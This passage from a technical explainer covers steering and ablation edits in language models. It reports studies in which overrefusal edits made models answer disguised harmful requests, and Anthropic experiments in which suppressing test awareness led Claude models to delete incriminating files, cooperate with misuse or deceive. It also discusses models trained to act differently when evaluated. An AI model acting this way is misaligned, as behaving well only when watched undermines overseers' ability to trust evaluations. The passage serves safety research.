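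A model's main and backup routes to an answer often depend on a shared signal. Four earlier heads normally send the copying heads a signal that marks which name to avoid. Wang and colleagues replaced these four heads' outputs with values from sentences in which the two people had swapped roles. The right name's average margin over the wrong one fell from 3.55 to −3.16, so the wrong name now led by almost as much as the right one had. The later heads could still respond to the edit but did not restore the answer, presumably because the backups rely on the same signal as the main copying heads.

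The two experiments also changed the signal in different ways. Ablating the copying heads left the task unfinished, and later heads could still finish it. Reversing the earlier signal gave the later heads a complete but wrong signal, and nothing in their input showed that it was wrong. If layers work by improving a draft, replacing a concept's value should generally work better than deleting it. However, this is one task in one small model, and Patrawala and colleagues' results suggest that later layers sometimes counteract additions too.

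Redundancy in later layers also can't undo an edit that replaces all the activations at one layer, because the original information has no other route to those later layers. Multiple realizability is therefore mainly a problem for narrow edits, especially ablations, and for claims that one component is responsible for a behavior. However, a very broad edit also replaces everything else the model had computed about the message.

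### Editing several places at once

A compromise is to edit the main route and its backups together. In the earlier example, ablating the copying heads lowered the margin by 1. Suppose ablating the backup heads alone lowers it by 0.5. The separate effects add up to 1.5, but ablating both groups together lowers the margin by 2.5, leaving only the 1.5 points that come from everything else. In GPT-2 small, ablating the three main heads and eight backups together likewise did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects.

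A researcher who tests one place at a time would therefore underestimate what a combined edit can do, but she can't test every combination. The 144 heads in GPT-2 small form 10,296 pairs and 487,344 groups of three. If she removes the main heads first, she needs to test each remaining head only twice. Gong and colleagues' search took about six minutes on an 8-billion-parameter model. If removing the first set of backups doesn't stop the behavior, she can add them to the main set and search again.

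Editing more places can also cause more side effects. Gong and colleagues measured how much each combined ablation changed the model's predictions on unrelated text, using a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. The difference was 0.09 when they removed the main heads and the known backups, and 0.14 when they removed the main heads and the top eight heads from their method. It was 0.47 when they instead chose the eight heads with the largest effects after the main heads were removed, without subtracting the effects those heads had before the removal. These eight probably included heads that the model needs for many other tasks.

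When a model writes a long reply, even a thorough edit at one layer leaves unchanged the user's question and the text already written, and the model can use both at every new token. McKenzie and colleagues combined two edits by steering the model and removing the 26 features that helped it recover. This prevented about a quarter of the successful recoveries.

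## Refusals and test awareness: effects outside the edited concept

An edit can change its target as intended and still damage behavior that the experimenter did not check. Some researchers steer models to refuse fewer harmless requests, and need to know whether the models still refuse dangerous ones. Laboratories also steer models away from the idea that someone is testing them, to learn how the models would behave in real use, and need to know whether the edit changed anything else.

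### Fewer refusals of harmless requests

Companies train language models to refuse dangerous requests, but the models also refuse some harmless ones that sound dangerous, such as a question about making a realistic prop knife for a play. Goyal and Daumé (2026), in *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, tested edits meant to reduce this overrefusal. An edit is specific if it changes only its target, and they check this at three levels:

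- General specificity means that the model stays fluent and does as well as before on unrelated tests of knowledge and mathematics.
- Control specificity means that closely related behavior stays the same. Here, the model should still refuse plainly harmful requests.
- Robust specificity means that the related behavior also holds up on unfamiliar inputs, such as harmful requests that someone has disguised to get past the model's safeguards.

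Goyal and Daumé reviewed twelve earlier steering methods and benchmarks. Eight tested general specificity, two tested control specificity, and none tested robust specificity.

The researchers applied five methods to four models with roughly 2 to 8 billion parameters. Four of the methods add a vector that points from refusals of harmless requests toward helpful answers. To preserve refusals of harmful requests, the researchers also put examples of those refusals on the side the vector points toward.

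The fifth method, partial orthogonalization, separates the directions for the two kinds of refusal. Suppose that, compared with ordinary requests, overrefused requests differ along (0.6, 0.8) and truly harmful ones along (1, 0). The method subtracts the overlap from the first direction and ablates only the remainder, (0, 0.8). This leaves the first coordinate of the activation, which marks harmful requests, unchanged.

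The table shows this fifth method's results as percentages before and after the edit. Software counted a request as answered if the reply contained no refusal phrase, and a safety classifier judged the replies to harmful requests.

| Model | Harmless requests answered | Harder harmless requests answered | Knowledge test (MMLU) | Safe replies to harmful requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 84 → 93 | 43 → 100 | 55 → 54 | 97 → 94 |
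| Qwen 2.5 7B | 84 → 91 | 52 → 87 | 62 → 60 | 88 → 93 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 68 → 96 | 64 → 92 | 49 → 51 | 95 → 96 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 63 → 72 | 35 → 55 | 29 → 29 | 92 → 96 |

By these measures the edit looks precise. The other methods did similarly well, with a few exceptions. One method lowered Qwen's score on the knowledge test by 29 percentage points, and a probe's direction lowered the rate of safe replies in the larger Llama model by 10 points. Leaving out the examples of genuine refusals changed the results little.

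For the disguised requests, however, every method made all four models more likely to give harmful replies than without steering. The methods that reduced overrefusal most also tended to increase harmful replies most.

Part of the contrast comes from how the researchers tuned the edits. They chose the strength and location that, on validation examples, gave the largest difference between the share of harmless requests answered and the share of plainly harmful requests answered. The models' good behavior on other plainly harmful requests was therefore partly a result of this selection, which did nothing to protect them against disguised requests.

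Goyal and Daumé also suggest a mechanism. When they plotted a model's activations, disguised harmful requests lay close to harmless ones. An edit that makes the model more willing to answer requests with harmless-looking activations would therefore also make it more willing to answer the disguised ones. This is plausible, but the plots show only two of the thousands of dimensions, and Goyal and Daumé did not test whether moving the disguised requests away from the harmless ones would restore the refusals. Tuning the edit on known disguises might help, though they warn that it may not protect against new ones.

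### Side effects on other behaviors

Overrefusal and refusal are closely related, so an edit to one unsurprisingly affects the other. In *SteeringControl*, Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025) looked for effects on less obviously related behaviors. They steered Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B on one of three targets at a time: refusal of harmful requests, hallucination, or demographic bias. They then measured the other two targets and ten behaviors they never steered, including sycophancy, moral judgment, political views, and whether the model describes itself as human-like.

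To compare methods across targets, they score effectiveness as the share of the possible improvement that an edit achieves:

(steered score − original score) / (1 − original score)

An edit that raises a score from 0.60 to 0.80 achieves half of the possible improvement. A second measure, entanglement, is how much the edit changes behaviors other than the target.

Of the five methods tested, ablating the difference between two average activations throughout the model changed the targets most, but it also caused the most entanglement, or side effects outside the target. A variant that ablates the same kind of direction but then restores a typical level along it changed the targets less and had clearly fewer side effects. No method was best for every model and target.

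Earlier studies of refusal steering had usually checked for side effects on truthfulness or reasoning, where Siu and colleagues found relatively small changes. They found larger changes in social behaviors such as sycophancy, and also among the three targets themselves. Some of the smaller shifts may be noise, because each social behavior had only 110 test prompts, which gives a margin of error of about 9 percentage points for a rate near 50 percent.

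Siu and colleagues also tried conditional steering, which applies the edit only when the activations are similar enough to a reference direction. This often reduced entanglement considerably, with only a small loss of effectiveness. It works by leaving unrelated prompts alone, so it can't be expected to help when the damage occurs on prompts that resemble the target. For example, a disguised harmful request might well trigger an edit meant for harmless requests.

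### Giving the named concept credit for a change

Even when an edit changes its target and little else, the concept it is named after may not be the reason. Luo and colleagues audited an anti-sycophancy vector in Qwen3-14B by comparing it with random and relabelled vectors. They also measured how much of the effect other directions could produce in the same model at matched strengths.

On average, random directions produced 26.5 percent of the steering vector's effect, far more than expected from their near-zero cosines with the vector. This suggests that about a quarter of the change might have come from any disturbance of that size.

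Luo and colleagues then pooled 960 directions, some random and the rest built in two ways from the model's own activations, and grouped them by their cosine similarity with the steering vector.

| Average cosine with the steering vector | Share of its effect |
|---|---|
| −0.88 | −80% |
| −0.49 | −17% |
| 0.00 | 29% |
| 0.30 | 73% |
| 0.69 | 91% |
| 1.00 | 100% |

The sign of the direction matters, so the effect is more than a general disturbance. But vectors with a cosine of 0.30 to the steering vector still produced almost three quarters of the effect, even though only 9 percent of their squared length lies along it. Outperforming random directions therefore doesn't show that the steering vector is the concept. The truly random directions all had cosines near zero, so the vectors in the 0.30 group came from the other two kinds and may have contained other useful components.

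Luo and colleagues ran a second experiment to test whether editing with the vector makes a model less sycophantic or merely contrary. A less sycophantic model should disagree with users only when they are wrong, whereas a contrary one would also disagree when they are right. For each of 64 facts, they wrote one prompt in which the user believes the fact and one in which the user believes something false. They tested two models and scored each in two ways.

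In all four cases, steering improved the score when the user was wrong, which is the result a paper on such a vector would normally report. In three of them, it also lowered the score when the user was right, which looks more like general opposition to the user than correction of mistakes.

Which model seemed to have a vector against sycophancy depended on the outcome measure. Qwen had the only case that passed with automatic scores, but when three people rated its written replies, steering raised the share giving the right fact to mistaken users by only 1.6 percentage points, too little to pass. DeepSeek-V2-Lite failed with both automatic scores, but in its written replies, the share giving the right fact rose by 17.2 points with mistaken users and did not fall with correct users.

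To check that a vector could pass the audit, Luo and colleagues also tested one that makes a model continue English text in French. It beat every kind of comparison vector in both models, so the audit can detect a strong effect. However, the researchers warn that these passes depend on an assumption about the relabelled vectors, and that small violations of it could overturn them.

### Why laboratories suppress test awareness

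Before releasing a model, a laboratory tests it in invented situations where it could do something wrong, such as deleting evidence of its own misconduct. If the model behaves well because it recognizes the test, it will behave better in the test than in real use.

Models sometimes write that a situation looks like a test, and when they do, they rarely misbehave. Discarding those replies and measuring misbehavior in the rest works only if a model always writes down its suspicion. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* (2025) gives reasons to doubt that it does. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote about tests more often as training progressed. Autoencoder features for fake, fictional and machine-generated text also became more active on the test scenarios, sometimes while the model was still reading the prompt.

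Recognizing a test is different from bringing it up. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) examines models' ability to tell tests from real use and their tendency to do so. According to Anthropic, UK AISI had found that Sonnet 4.5 was not especially good at recognizing tests when asked, compared with earlier models. Anthropic therefore thinks training mainly made an existing ability more prominent.

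### The first experiment, on Claude Sonnet 4.5

Anthropic collected fourteen vectors that might represent test awareness. Ten were autoencoder features, with labels such as "fake or suspicious content" and "living in a simulation or dream". Each of the other four was the difference between the activations for two short texts, such as one announcing a fictional scenario and one announcing a real one. The researchers subtracted the vectors one at a time, at every token, and observed how the model behaved.

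| Test | Unedited replies that mention a test | Misaligned actions, unedited | Misaligned actions, edited | Misaligned actions, older Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 invented scenarios | Over 80% | 0% | 0% to 8–9%, depending on the vector | About 11% |
| 50 chances to sabotage research | 100% | 0% | Up to a few percent | Over 40% |
| Chances to report or frame others for financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% | Not given |

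In the 100 scenarios, every vector made the model mention tests less often. The effect on misbehavior was much less consistent. Most vectors produced either no misbehavior or rates of 1 to 5 percent, where 1 percent is a single reply.

Ten random autoencoder features, scaled to the same length as the test-related ones, reduced mentions of tests by less and produced no misaligned actions. This is good evidence that disturbance alone did not cause the largest increases in misaligned actions. The control is weaker for the four vectors made from pairs of texts, because Anthropic did not scale those to the same length.

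One of those four produced the most striking example. The model played a company's AI assistant that had been sharing the company's proprietary techniques with students and could delete the incriminating files before an inspection. The unedited model refused and didn't mention a test. With the vector subtracted, the model completed its routine tasks and deleted the files without discussing whether it should. Anthropic reads the refusal as possible evidence of unspoken test awareness, but notes that the edit may instead have made the model reason worse.

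The 8 to 9 percent is the highest rate of misbehavior from any of the fourteen vectors, on scenarios designed to tempt the model, so it doesn't estimate how often Sonnet 4.5 misbehaves in real use. Anthropic uses it mainly to compare the model with Claude Sonnet 4. Even under the most effective edits, Sonnet 4.5 behaved slightly better than Sonnet 4, so test awareness probably explains only part of the improvement between the two.

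The same kind of edit raised the rate of misaligned actions more in an earlier version of Sonnet 4.5, saved partway through training, than in the final version. In some cases the rate rose above that of Claude Sonnet 4. Anthropic concludes that later training also improved the model in ways that don't depend on test awareness. The comparison does not rule out another explanation, that the earlier version was easier to disturb.

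### Later models and better controls

When Anthropic repeated the experiment on Claude Opus 4.5 with somewhat different vectors and tests, the effects were less clearly specific to test awareness. In long simulated conversations with another model acting as auditor, suppressing test awareness raised misbehavior modestly, but suppressing random features also raised it, to a lesser degree. Anthropic attributes some of the effect to steering of any kind pushing a model into unfamiliar states. On tests of deception and sycophancy, some of the test-awareness vectors made the model behave better, and random vectors sometimes changed the scores by similar amounts. Only a test that gives the model a chance to blackmail someone showed a small increase in misbehavior with some of the test-awareness vectors and none with random features.

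For Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic built the control vectors in the same way as the vectors it was testing, but took differences between pairs of sentences unrelated to good conduct, such as a train arriving at a station and a train leaving it. These controls are a closer match than a random feature because they include whatever the method itself adds to a vector.

Subtracting one of the four test-awareness vectors made the model mention tests less often and cooperate more with misuse and with harmful instructions from the operator. That vector came from a sentence describing the assistant as undergoing testing in a simulated conversation, minus a sentence describing it as having a conversation with a user. The other three vectors and the controls had much smaller effects on both test mentions and cooperation. In the tests that gave the model chances to commit sabotage, blackmail people or frame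 them for crimes, misbehavior stayed near zero with every vector, even where mentions of tests fell substantially.

There are two possible explanations for why only one vector worked. The model may have misbehaved because it was less suspicious of being tested, which fits the fact that this vector also reduced mentions of tests the most. But subtracting the vector also pushes the model toward an ordinary conversation with a user, where models usually try to be helpful. The misbehavior may have come from that helpfulness, since the largest increases were in cooperation with people who asked for something harmful.

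Anthropic also checked whether the edit removed the model's suspicion that it was being tested or only its written mentions of tests. It used an activation oracle, a model trained to describe another model's activations in ordinary language, on 50 randomly chosen tokens from each reply in the blackmail test. The edit nearly eliminated written mentions, but unspoken awareness, as measured by the oracle, was much reduced yet still fairly common. Written mentions are therefore a poor measure of how much of the concept this edit removes.

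The oracle may overstate how much test awareness remains, because a reply counted as test-aware if the oracle mentioned a test for even one of the 50 tokens. If it did so by mistake for 2 percent of tokens, independently of each other, it would flag 64 percent of replies from a model with no test awareness (1 − 0.98<sup>50</sup>).

Reports on more recent models show no steady trend. *Evaluation Awareness*, a summary of the results in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, describes the familiar pattern, in which suppressing test awareness increased cooperation with misuse but had little effect on deception or power-seeking. In Claude Opus 4.7, suppression increased deception more than in earlier models, according to longform.social's *Claude Opus 4.7 System Card*. It adds that Anthropic had not fully resolved this finding before release. Anthropic reports that Claude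 Sonnet 5 mentions tests significantly more often than its predecessors, and that this awareness has so far had "only modest behavioral effects".

Researchers outside the laboratory have found a related effect. *Linear Control of Test Awareness Reveals Differential Compliance in Reasoning Models* (2025) reports that steering test awareness in models that reason in writing before they answer can change how they respond to harmful requests.

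### What the misbehavior could mean

Suppose an edit suppresses test awareness and the model then misbehaves in 8 of 100 scenarios instead of none. The model may have behaved well in those 8 scenarios before the edit because it suspected a test. Or the edit may have weakened its good conduct directly, much as the heart drugs caused deaths by a route unrelated to the extra beats.

Anthropic considers a version of the second explanation, in which a vector mixes test awareness with ethical behavior. It thinks this is unlikely because the paired texts contain nothing about good or bad conduct and the features do not seem to represent it. But Mueller and colleagues found that a feature that responds to one concept can still affect others. The "fake or suspicious content" vector, one of the two with the broadest effects in Sonnet 4.5's simulated conversations, might also help a model detect suspicious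 requests.

Random controls show the effect of an arbitrary disturbance, so they cannot rule out a side effect specific to this vector. Adding the vector instead of subtracting it would not rule one out either, because if the vector mixes awareness with good conduct, reversing the edit would reverse its effect on both.

Other comparisons could separate the two explanations, because they predict different results.

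| Comparison | If lost suspicion causes the misbehavior | If the edit weakens good conduct directly |
|---|---|---|
| Apply the edit where the model suspects no test | Little change | Misbehavior rises |
| Make the scenarios more realistic, with no edit | Misbehavior rises | Little change |
| Apply the edit, then restore the later readout of test awareness | The increase disappears | The increase remains |
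| Apply the edit to a model known to behave the same whether tested or not | Little change | Misbehavior rises |

The financial crimes test comes closest to the first comparison. Sonnet 4.5 mentioned a test in only 10 percent of its replies, and suppressing its test awareness produced no misaligned actions. This fits the first explanation only weakly, because the model may have had suspicions it did not write down, and a scenario that tempts it too little would produce no misaligned actions under any edit.

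Rewriting scenarios to be more realistic changes the model's suspicion through its input, which avoids the side effects of editing with a vector. Ideally, the unedited model would misbehave in rewritten versions of the same 8 scenarios where the edited model misbehaved. But a rewrite can also change how tempting or harmful the action seems. A researcher could check this by asking people or another model to rate both versions for temptation and harm without telling them which is which.

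Restoring the readout, the test for a bypass described earlier, would also be misleading here if the probe were incomplete. The oracle's results for Opus 4.6 suggest that suspicion may be hard to capture fully.

The last comparison requires a model whose behavior in real use is already known. *Tim Hua's Shortform* describes training models to act differently when they are being evaluated. With such a model, a researcher can check whether suppressing test awareness brings out the behavior the model was trained to show in real use. A second model, trained to behave well in both settings, can show whether the same edit causes misbehavior that would not occur in real use. However, results from specially trained models may not carry over to ordinary ones, since the training may give them a simpler and more separate representation of testing.

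Even clear evidence that a model misbehaves because it no longer suspects a test would not show how it behaves in real use. Anthropic points out in its report on Opus 4.6 that wondering about a test may be part of how the model recognizes misuse. A request to help poison someone is suspicious whether it comes from a researcher or a criminal, and the model may wonder whether it is being tested in both cases. If so, suppressing that thought would make the model less careful than it is with real users, and the edited model's behavior would be too pessimistic a forecast of real use.

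To check this, a laboratory could compare the unedited model's test awareness on real and invented attempts at misuse. Similar levels would mean that the edit removes a protection the model also has in real use. If awareness were much lower on the real attempts, the tests would be making the model look safer than it is. Anthropic's finding that Sonnet 5 can largely tell tests from real use does not answer the question, because most real use is harmless and gives the model little reason for suspicion.
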